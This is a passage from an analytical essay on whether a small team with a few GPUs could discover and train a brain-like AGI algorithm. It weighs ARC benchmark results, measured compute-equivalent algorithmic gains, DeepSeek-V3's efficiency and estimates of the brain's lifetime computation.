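HRM and TRM are much narrower than one would guess from their scores. ARC Prize measured HRM at 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, below the 41% that its creators had reported on public ones. It then retrained HRM using only the worked examples from the 400 puzzles in the public test, without the 560 other puzzles it was originally trained on. HRM still scored 31% on those 400 puzzles, so most of its ability came from training on the examples in the puzzles it was about to solve. The model never saw the answers to the test grids, so this wasn't cheating, but it had learned little that carried over from one puzzle to another.

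A person solves a puzzle by looking at its examples. HRM and TRM receive only the test grid and an identification number, and must already have learned in training which rule goes with that number. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct numbers with blank or random ones in the version of TRM that ARC Prize had trained, and the model's score fell from 40% to zero.

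They also found that about a quarter of the score came from voting. The standard procedure gives the model 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, for instance with the colours swapped, and takes the most common answer. With a single try at each original puzzle, TRM solved 29.25%. Repeated revision added little, since accuracy was already 38.25% after the first recursion step and ended at 40.5%.

TRM can tackle an unfamiliar puzzle only after more training. For *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) trained a version for 48 hours on four H100s, then much more briefly on the contest's own tasks. It solved 6.67% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Another small program, CompressARC, has only 76,000 weights and trains from scratch on each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solves 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set, taking about 20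 minutes per puzzle on one gaming graphics card. These results are impressive for so little hardware, but neither program can do anything outside the kind of puzzle it has trained on.

Large models have since moved well ahead. ARC Prize (2025) reports that by December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and a system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54%. On ARC-AGI-1, *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5, and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.52 a puzzle, compared with $1.76 for ARC Prize's copy of TRM, so the small model no longer has an advantage even on price.

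The comparison somewhat overstates the large models' ability. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 used the correct colour codes for ARC grids without being told that the puzzles came from ARC, which strongly suggests that its training data included many of them. The newest set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games that a player has to explore. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's model under standard conditions. TRM produces one answer to one fixed input, so it couldn't play these games without a redesign.

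### Finding an algorithm and proving that it works

The second premise doesn't require any particular small team to succeed, only that one of them does. The 2025 ARC contest alone attracted 1,455 teams. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding some important algorithm, there would be a 77% chance that at least one team found it. But in more than half of the cases where anyone succeeded, at least two teams would. Real teams read the same papers, so their successes would tend to come together even more often. (AI systems that do research could add many more searchers, mostly at the companies that can afford to run them.)

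A few people can find important parts of an AI system, and sometimes a combination of parts that changes a field. A university group can sometimes afford the early experiments. Chollet and colleagues also think there is still room for new ideas. They consider accuracy on the first two ARC sets to be mainly an engineering problem now, but think that solving the puzzles as efficiently as people do still depends on fundamental science.

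A few people would find it harder to prove that their algorithm is general. AlexNet and TRM were each scored on a public test that a small team could afford to take, and the scores settled whether the methods worked on those tests. TRM's scores couldn't show whether the method would also learn language or run a business. A team could even have the right algorithm and drop it, because some improvements look modest in small experiments and become valuable only in large ones.

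If Byrnes is right that one gaming card can train a human-level system, this problem largely disappears, because the team can train the system and see what it does. Otherwise the team has to persuade somebody with far more hardware to test the idea, which usually means publishing it. Jolicoeur-Martineau published TRM in October 2025. The contest closed on 3 November, and the winning entry, from a different team, already included components based on her model.

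## How much computing power a short algorithm needs

The third premise is that a small team that has found its algorithm can also pay for the training run. That depends on how much compute the team has and how much less its algorithm needs than the algorithms everyone else uses. Nobody can measure that saving for an algorithm that doesn't exist yet, but researchers have measured it for existing algorithms, and their results give some idea of how large an improvement the team would need.

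### A month on 32 chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the peak speed of an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the more common choice for training, the chip is half as fast. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose again that the team gets 40% of the peak speed. In 30 days, 32 chips can then perform

32 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

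xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the most of any model for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025. That is about 15,000 times as much computation as the team can do in a month, so the team would need about 1,250 years to repeat the training run.

A different calculation gives a similar answer. The largest data centre of December 2025 could have trained GPT-4 more than 20 times in a month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so twenty runs would take about 13,000 times as much computation as the team can do in a month.

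Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the gap. Grok 4 also used an unusually large amount of compute for its level of ability. The news site Transformer reports in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that people who assessed Grok 4 didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used about a fifth as much compute, so the team's gap to GPT-5 would be 3,000-fold. But the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the gap has probably widened since September 2025.

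### Gains that stay the same and gains that grow

Researchers measure an algorithmic improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Most estimates treat this gain as a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as a function *f*(*C*), because the gain may depend on the size of the training run. If the old method uses compute *C*, the new method reaches the same performance with *C*/*f*(*C*).

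The table compares two hypothetical algorithms. The first has a constant gain of 4. The second has a gain of 2 when the old method uses 10^18 FLOP, and its gain doubles with each tenfold increase in that compute.

| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Compute with the constant gain of 4 | Size of the growing gain | Compute with the growing gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2 | 5 × 10^17 |
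| 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 8 | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 32 | 3.1 × 10^20 |
| 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 128 | 7.8 × 10^21 |
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 512 | 2.0 × 10^23 |

At 10^18 FLOP, the first improvement is twice as good as the second, so somebody who compared them at that scale would pick the first. At 10^26 FLOP, the second is 128 times as good as the first. An improvement like the second is scale-dependent.

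To match a rival that trains with the old method on 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the 32-chip team needs a gain of about 15,000 at that scale. The growing gain in the table would reach only about 830. The run would then take 18 months instead of 1,250 years, which is still long enough for a rival to hear of the idea.

The distinction also affects how to read estimates of past progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* assumes, in its main calculation, that better software saves the same factor of compute at every scale. It notes that the saving could be larger for bigger runs, but leaves measuring this to future work because that would require comparing frontier models of very different sizes. If an old invention saved more compute in bigger runs, training ever larger models would produce gains that looked like a steady stream of new inventions.

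### What the Transformer gained over the LSTM

A statistical study by Anson Ho and others concluded that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were behind such estimates, Gundlach and colleagues, most of whom work at MIT, tried to reproduce that total by combining the gains from individual inventions.

They started with a transformer of 3.6 million weights, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the gains were small. SwiGLU, one of the components in Barnett's catalogue, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of marking word positions cut it by a factor of 1.44. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from a change to how the network normalises its numbers.

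Even these figures overstate the total gain. Multiplying the separate gains together, along with the gain from switching to the transformer, gives 21.7, but the researchers found a gain of only 7.9 when they compared the complete modern model with the older kind of network. An old component often works worse in a modern design than in the one it was built for, so replacing components one at a time makes each new one look more valuable than it was.

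The older network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary of what it has read, whereas a transformer can look back directly at any earlier word in the passage. The researchers trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. They then fitted the results with a standard formula,

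loss = 1.9 + *A* × *C*^(−*α*).

Here 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, since text is partly unpredictable, and *α* measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. They found an *α* of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the transformer's loss falls faster, its efficiency gain over the LSTM grows with the size of the run, rising from 7.9-fold to 29-fold over the range they compared. Setting the loss equal in the two formulas shows that the gain grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

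They also trained a transformer with the 2017 versions of several components, and its *α* was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. So improvements to the transformer since 2017 mostly reduced the computing power needed by a constant factor, while the reduction from the change of architecture grew with scale.

The second scale-dependent change was a better rule for dividing compute between more weights and more text, which required no new architecture. OpenAI researchers published a rule in 2020, but it favoured weights too strongly. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers should increase the two about equally. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from this change is about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4-fold at 10^22 and 7-fold at 10^23.

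The researchers then extended both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the typical compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, and everything else together 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, their shares are most fairly compared using logarithms, which attribute 88% of the total to the two scale-dependent changes.

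At the lowest compute level compared, around 10^15 FLOP, the total gain was less than 100-fold, even after adding outside estimates for better data and other factors that couldn't be tested. A small team that had stayed at that scale since 2012 would have missed most of the progress that benefited larger developers.

### How far the extrapolation goes

The weak point is the extrapolation from the experiments to 2023. Training the largest models in the study took between 1 × 10^17 and 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the rule of six FLOP per weight per token. The figure of 3,360 applies at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so the researchers extended their curves by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI made this objection to an earlier version of the study and added that the strength of scale dependence might itself change with scale.

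Small errors in the slopes change the total a lot over that distance. If the difference between the two values of *α* were 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still matched the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. The researchers also had little guidance for tuning large LSTMs, because the field stopped working on them. People spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and the same effort might have improved the LSTM results.

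Both totals concern the loss on a body of web text and leave out the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. The research organisation Forethought suspects that those stages depend on scale too (*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, August 2026). A model that practises on problems with checkable answers learns from its successes, so a model too weak to solve any of them has nothing to learn from. Forethought admits that nobody has measured the gain from such training as a function of compute.

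Forethought has firmer evidence about mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues counted this design as a constant 2x gain. Forethought cites two later studies that found the gain grows with compute, one estimating 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20. Their estimates differ widely, but both would raise the share of progress that depends on scale.

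So the rise from 7.9 to 29 is a fairly solid result, and the factor of 3,360 is a rough guess at what happens if the same trend continues.

### What a team with few chips would see

When an idea's gain grows with scale, a small team has to test it in small runs, where the gain is smallest. If the team splits its month of computing into 100 experiments, each gets about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a millionth of the Grok 4 run. At that size, the Chinchilla correction would have reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 1.5. A badly chosen learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, could easily hide a gain that small.

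Small experiments can mislead good researchers, as they did with OpenAI's 2020 rule. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models. By Barnett's count, the experiments reported in the Chinchilla study would use the team's entire budget for more than three months.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) gives another example. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, appeared in 2019. It seemed to offer little because researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had enough memory without it. It became valuable once models grew large enough for memory to be a constraint.

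A small team could also make the opposite mistake and spend a year on the wrong algorithm because it did well in small experiments. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has objected that people can extrapolate from small experiments. He also points out that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford a frontier-sized run. The study by Gundlach and colleagues may itself be the best evidence for his view. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, chips two generations older than the H100, and the transformer's steeper slope was clearly visible. A small team that trains its model at ten sizes instead of one has a reasonable chance of noticing a gain that grows with scale.

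Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now means dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is at least as much as the 32-chip team owns. That is a good reason to expect large companies to find such improvements sooner, but it doesn't show that a small team can't find them. The team's 32 chips could perform all the operations in one of Gundlach and colleagues' largest runs in under 20 seconds. The transformer's estimated gain was already 77 at the compute levels of 2017, so a team that size would very probably have noticed it.

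The difficulty is greatest for ideas whose gain starts late, as Chinchilla's did. Forethought points out that more compute makes such ideas easier to spot, even for mediocre researchers. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a clumsy version would beat an LSTM by a huge factor at today's scale. On this view, a small team has little time to exploit such an idea before somebody with more chips finds it.

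*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large training runs because they expected to make large runs. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have looked for methods that get more out of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. This possibility makes the record of the past decade weaker evidence about what a small team could find. But it is only a suggestion so far, because there is no small-run algorithm comparable to the transformer.

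### What compute explains across 809 models

The experiments above compare algorithms directly, at tiny scale. The alternative is to look at models that companies have actually released. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. (Neil Thompson is also an author of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, so the two aren't fully independent.)

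Their measure of ability is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Let *y* be a model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and *c* its training compute. They fitted the equation

ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ *c* + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%. In the first term after the constant, ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%. The period effect covers improvements that spread to every developer over time. The developer effect covers whatever makes one company's models consistently better than expected from their compute, and the remainder covers everything specific to a single model.

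An effect in this equation corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which compute would have to increase to raise the score by the same amount. For example, the period effect for the last third of the sample is 0.69, which gives a gain of 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. A developer in late 2024 therefore needed about 7.5 times less compute to reach a given score than a similar developer in early 2023.

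Developers differed by much more than that. The most efficient, Nvidia and Microsoft, got about 61 times as much out of their compute as the reference group of small developers. Models from the same company also varied widely. After adjusting for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

But at the frontier, these differences were small compared with the growth in compute. Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The corrected score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, while compute grew about 5,000 times. That growth alone would have raised the score's log-odds by 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5. Overall, they attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute.

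Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation, not 80–90%, and 47% remained unexplained even after also accounting for date and developer. Better methods mattered far more for reaching a modest score with little compute than they did among the top models.

The factor of 5,000 is also doubtful. It relies on an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI hasn't published the real figure. Epoch AI's estimate is 6.4 × 10^25, about 60 times lower. By that estimate, frontier compute grew only about 80-fold, and it would account for roughly 60% of the improvement in log-odds if the 0.79 stayed the same. Epoch AI calls its estimate imprecise and seems to have inferred it from GPT-4.5's test scores, so it can't be used to determine how efficient the model was.

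The study has other limits. It relies mainly on one test, though a second, of mathematics, gave similar results. It leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the researchers had no data on the compute this uses. When they added the ten reasoning models they knew of, progress at the frontier appeared to depend somewhat less on scale. The data stop in March 2025, and Epoch AI has since said that capabilities improved over the following year without much growth in training compute.

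The direction of the result is still believable because it agrees with how the leading companies spend their money. The exact share is much less certain than "80–90%" suggests.

### The gap against the measured gains

The next table compares the team's 15,000-fold gap with the gains that researchers have measured or estimated. The first row comes from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), in which Josephson and four colleagues added three standard improvements to a small version of GPT-2.

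| Comparison | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Three improvements to a small GPT-2 (Josephson) | 3.5 |
| Shared progress from early 2023 to late 2024 (Mertens and colleagues) | 7.5 |
| LSTM to modern transformer at about 10^15 FLOP (Gundlach and colleagues) | 7.9 |
| Most efficient developers against small developers (Mertens and colleagues) | 61 |
| LSTM to the models of 2023, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3,360 |
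| Needed for 32 chips to match Grok 4 in a month | 15,000 |

Multiplying the rows together would be a mistake, because they overlap and the factor of 61 compares the best developers with small ones. In the same regression, OpenAI is about 10 times as efficient as the small developers, with a wide margin of error, so the most efficient developer is only about six times as efficient as OpenAI. Part of that lead probably comes from better training data, including text that larger models wrote. On average, the small developers got the least out of their compute.

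The row for the models of 2023 understates the gain available to the small team, because its compute of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is less than half of the team's monthly budget. Extending the same curves to the full budget gives a gain of about 5,000. A modern model that the team trained in a month would match an LSTM trained on about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of what Grok 4 took. If every large company still used LSTMs and only this team had the transformer and its later improvements, the team could roughly catch up with the largest run in the world within two or three months.

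The necessary gain is about as large as all the progress in language-model algorithms between 2012 and 2023, as far as the extrapolation can be trusted, so it isn't absurd. But the team would need to find a single algorithm that adds another decade's worth of progress beyond the transformer, and every large company would have to miss it. The earlier progress came from many groups, which published most of it, and large companies adopted it as it appeared. People who expect a small team to manage this usually point to the human brain, which learns from far less data than a language model does.

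An algorithmic gain helps the team overtake the companies only while they don't have it too. If the team publishes an algorithm with a gain of 15,000, or somebody leaks it, a company with 15,000 times the team's compute can use it for a much larger run. Whether that run would produce a much more capable system depends on how well the algorithm scales, and the transformer scaled very well.

### DeepSeek-V3

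DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the model people most often cite to argue against the importance of compute. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report (2024)*, it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time. DeepSeek trained it in 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.6 million.

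Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek needed for a model that performed at least as well. Much of the saving came from a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek also compressed the model's working memory and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

The run was still far beyond a small team. Its 2.788 million chip-hours would take about ten years on 32 chips. The operation count gives nearly the same result. Training 37 billion active weights on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 100 times the team's monthly compute budget. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics (2025)* predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP from standard formulas and concluded that DeepSeek's architecture still follows the known scaling laws.

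DeepSeek-V3 is evidence against the view that only giant companies can train good models. A start-up with the $20 million that Carmack had raised could have rented the chips for three such training runs, at $5.6 million each. With 2,048 chips for two months, that start-up would no longer be a small team, but it wouldn't need billions of dollars. DeepSeek says the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. A newcomer without DeepSeek's results would have to pay for some of that work as well.

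The model also poses a problem for Mertens and colleagues, who put its compute at 10^25.8 FLOP. The rule of six gives that figure if all 671 billion weights are counted, but each chip would have had to run at about three times the H100's peak 8-bit speed to finish in the reported time. The estimate that counts only the active weights must be much more accurate.

That correction matters for a second analysis, in which Mertens and colleagues left out secret models to check that their results didn't depend on guesses about them. DeepSeek-V3 was the best model left, with a corrected score of 73.2%, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 70B. With the lower compute figure, it used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2. If the regression's 0.79 still holds, compute explains about a quarter of the improvement in log-odds, and better methods and data must explain most of the rest. This shows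 that a company can come close to the frontier with far less compute than the leaders use, but it doesn't show that compute hardly matters there, since DeepSeek-V3 was unusually efficient.

DeepSeek has since used its efficiency to build bigger models. *DeepSeek-V4 (2026)* describes a flagship with 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active for each token. Three months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026)* introduced a smaller model that activates 8 or 16 billion weights and, before the later stages of training, performs about as well as the flagship. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better selection of training data. Training a model with that many active weights on the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3 would take 32 H100s roughly two to four years.

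## Whether an undiscovered algorithm could run on a few chips

The gains researchers have measured so far come from language models. Byrnes considers them irrelevant to the algorithm he expects, because learning methods can differ considerably in how ability depends on compute, as LSTMs and transformers do. If he is right, the 15,000-fold gain that a small team needs might come from replacing the transformer's learning method instead of improving it.

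### The case for a simple core

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he believes the cortex is one largely uniform learning algorithm that begins with random connections and learns nearly everything it knows. He concludes that the algorithm can learn almost anything, because people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Like Carmack, he takes the small genome as a sign that the algorithm is fairly simple.

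He then argues that this algorithm is not a language model. A language model gets most of its abilities by imitating text that people have already written. But children who grow up with no grammatical language around them create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language. Byrnes thinks language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that developers are making up for its absence with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

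Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neuroscience and graphics-chip programming, disputes the second step. He cites studies that compared brain activity with the inner workings of language models, and concludes that the brain's language areas compute mostly the same thing as the models. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which the visual cortex is a convolutional network, but scientists have invented only a plainer kind of network. They would find similar features in similar layers and wrongly announce a match.

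That is a good reason to distrust the comparisons, but it isn't evidence that the cortex does something different. Byrnes says his view rests largely on "lots of opinions" about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the essay. One of his readers suspects that the cortex works roughly like a transformer and that the abilities language models lack come from other parts of the brain. If so, companies that already have language models could add the missing parts, and a small team would have no special advantage.

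### The compute in a human lifetime

Byrnes guesses that the new algorithm could train a human-level system with 1,000 times less compute than language models were using in 2022. He uses GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as his reference point, so the run would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. He also says one gaming card would be enough, though he expects real researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At 40% of peak speed, that comes to only 5 × 10^21 FLOP, so he evidently means all these figures as rough estimates.

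One can check the guess by counting the operations a brain performs while a person grows up. A reply to Byrnes's essay puts the total at perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would correspond to about 5 × 10^14 operations a second for 20 years. On 32 H100s at 40% of peak speed, the same number of operations would take

3 × 10^23 / (32 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.4 × 10^7 seconds,

or about nine months. The reply prices the computation at roughly $200,000 and expects the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, it would cost about $420,000, which a modest start-up could still pay.

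The weak point is the estimate of how much computation a brain does in a second. In a report published by Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith describes one method that starts from 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying these ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. Carlsmith warns that these are back-of-the-envelope calculations. They are estimates of how much compute would be enough with the right software, and the minimum could be lower.

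In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes favors the low end of Carlsmith's ranges, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP a second. He thinks it fair to divide that by about 100, because programmers would copy the brain's learning algorithm without simulating its neurons. He compares this to emulating old video games. A perfectly faithful emulator of the 3-megahertz Super Nintendo struggled on a 3-gigahertz PC, while less faithful ones had run the same games on 25-megahertz machines. But Byrnes says he offers no justification for the factor of 100, and he keeps 10^14 as a "very conservative upper bound". That is about the speed he gives for Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card.

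Cannell's estimate in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* is much higher, at 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. It counts 32 years of learning and adjusts for how badly graphics chips suit a brain's sparse connections. The table shows how long the computation would take under each estimate. The rows for Byrnes assume 20 years of learning, and every row assumes the chips run at 40% of peak speed.

| Estimate of a lifetime's compute | FLOP | On 32 H100s | On one RTX 4090 |
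|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, after dividing by 100 | 6 × 10^20 | 14 hours | 7 months |
| The reply's estimate, 100 times lower | 3 × 10^21 | 3 days | 3 years |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 6 × 10^22 | 2 months | 60 years |
| The reply's estimate | 3 × 10^23 | 9 months | 290 years |
| Cannell, low end | 10^24 | 2.5 years | 950 years |
| The reply's estimate, 100 times higher | 3 × 10^25 | 75 years | 29,000 years |
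| Cannell, high end | 10^26 | 250 years | 95,000 years |

An error of a factor of 100 in the reply's figure would change the answer. With that figure, a small team could make about one attempt a year, which is very little for people still working out the algorithm. If the true figure is 100 times lower, the team could train a new mind twice a week and learn from each failure, but if it is 100 times higher, the team has no chance. A single gaming card finishes within a year only in the top row, which includes the factor of 100 that Byrnes doesn't defend.

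Frontier companies have already used more compute than any figure in the table. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is roughly 1,700 human lifetimes of computation by the reply's estimate and five by Cannell's highest, and the model still fell well short of doing everything people can do. So there seems to be room for a better algorithm, even on assumptions that Byrnes rejects. How much room depends on how much computation a human lifetime involves, which is uncertain.

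### Whether the brain is already near the limit

Yudkowsky has argued that AI could greatly surpass the brain because the brain is wasteful. In a passage that Cannell quotes, he estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. Cannell replies that a millionfold improvement would leave about one electronvolt for each synaptic operation, too little for ordinary circuits to work reliably. He thinks the brain is close to the best that anyone could build with comparable size, speed and materials.

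This may well be right, but it does little to weaken Byrnes's argument, which treats the brain as an upper bound and doesn't depend on beating it. Energy use doesn't matter to his argument either. A brain uses about 20 watts, and a chip that used 1,000 times as much to do the same work would cost $2 an hour in electricity. Cannell's main essay on the subject, *Brain Efficiency*, states that it does not directly address how well the brain's learned software suits important tasks.

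His argument about software is a stronger objection to the idea that an undiscovered algorithm could run on a few chips. He says that evolution has tested designs for hundreds of millions of years, and that different lineages of animals arrived at similar solutions. Researchers have now rediscovered those solutions in the form of neural networks, so he concludes that a vastly better undiscovered design is unlikely. He adds that good programmers quickly find what new hardware can do, citing Carmack, whose games got close to the limit of each generation of PCs.

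The evolutionary part of this argument shows, at most, that nothing greatly outperforms the brain. Byrnes's claim only requires an algorithm that matches the brain, and today's models learn from far more data than people do. Cannell sees this as a tradeoff in which the brain uses a bigger network to learn from less experience. He estimates that training the brain's language areas takes about 10^22 operations, compared with 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3. If he is right, an algorithm as good as the brain's would cut the computation for that task by a factor of about 30, which is useful but far short of 15,000.

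Cannell's most practical objection concerns memory. A chip has to fetch a network's weights before it can use them, and an RTX 4090 fetches about 10^12 bytes a second. He estimates that running 10^14 synapses would take 100 such cards. An H100 is about three times as fast at this, so the small team's 32 chips could run roughly one brain's worth of synapses at human speed. At that speed, the network would need a lifetime to learn what a person learns in one. Developers speed up training by processing many examples each time they fetch the weights, and Byrnes expects a new algorithm to learn from many experiences in parallel too. Cannell still thinks training would take about 1,000 chips because of memory.

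Byrnes answers that the brain stores far less than its number of synapses suggests. He first guessed 10 gigabytes or less, then raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised 9,000 books. He says this hardly changes his conclusion, since he had left himself a wide margin. But the RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for his first estimate but not for 100 gigabytes. Cannell also objects that compressing a network generally increases the computation needed to run it.

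### Rival architectures

Another objection is based on recent language models. Several newer designs, including Mamba, RWKV and an updated LSTM called xLSTM, do about as well as the transformer without clearly beating it. One of Byrnes's readers took this to mean that they all face the same limit and that most further gains will come from scale. A second reader replied that the limit might come from the approach these designs share.

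I think the second reader has the stronger argument. All these designs learn by predicting the next token of text. Their similar performance is good evidence that a small team won't get a huge gain by rearranging the same parts. It is much weaker evidence about a system that learns in another way, and nobody has such a system to test.

### What evolution has already paid for

An estimate based on the compute of one human lifetime leaves out the very long time evolution took to shape the learning machinery a newborn starts with. Some critics therefore want to give weight to totals closer to the compute of evolution, which would be out of reach for any team. The usual reply is that evolution is a very inefficient search, since each animal provides little information beyond whether it left offspring.

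Byrnes accepts that the brain contains some finely tuned structure, such as the sizes of its parts and how fast they learn, but he doubts there is too much of it for a small team to work out by trial and error. The genome's small size partly supports him because it limits how much structure evolution can have passed on, but even a little structure could be hard to rediscover. If tuning takes a hundred full training runs, the team needs each run to last days, because a hundred nine-month runs would take 75 years.

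### The first version is usually wasteful

Even if the mature algorithm fits on a few chips, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects worse versions to come first, perhaps needing 1,000 times more compute than a human lifetime. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a much bigger cluster will have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research. The reply puts a lifetime at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so such a version would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to what xAI used for Grok 4 and within reach of only a few companies.

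Byrnes doubts that the first success will happen on the biggest computers. He says that people run far more experiments on small clusters, and that a university group with a promising method would probably make it work on the machines it had. He also expects researchers to fix obvious waste early, since nobody would wait a year for a run to finish if a few months of work could shorten it.

But his own hardware estimate is for three years after the method has become widely known, not for a first version. He gave a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 could by then run an AGI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. He thinks the most likely way he could be wrong is that researchers miss an important principle of the brain's design and make up for it with scale, which would be hard for a team with 32 chips.

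In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026, Byrnes says he thinks the common claim that language models became thousands of times more efficient through a long series of improvements is misleading. Apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, he credits better learning algorithms with less than a tenfold gain since 2018. This matters because if every new method needed a long series of improvements to become efficient, the first version of his algorithm would be hopelessly inefficient.

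Byrnes's example is nanochat, another of Karpathy's programs, which can train a model to match GPT-2 for $73, down from about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from code that uses the chips well. He then gives two reasons why a similar history wouldn't hold back a brain-like system. Its abilities wouldn't depend on training data, so the factor for better data wouldn't apply. It would also need so little compute that researchers could test improvements much faster.

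Critics pointed out that the leading open models use many techniques missing from the count, and Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5 times to 10 times. He describes the essay as quick work by a non-expert and the comparison as weak evidence.

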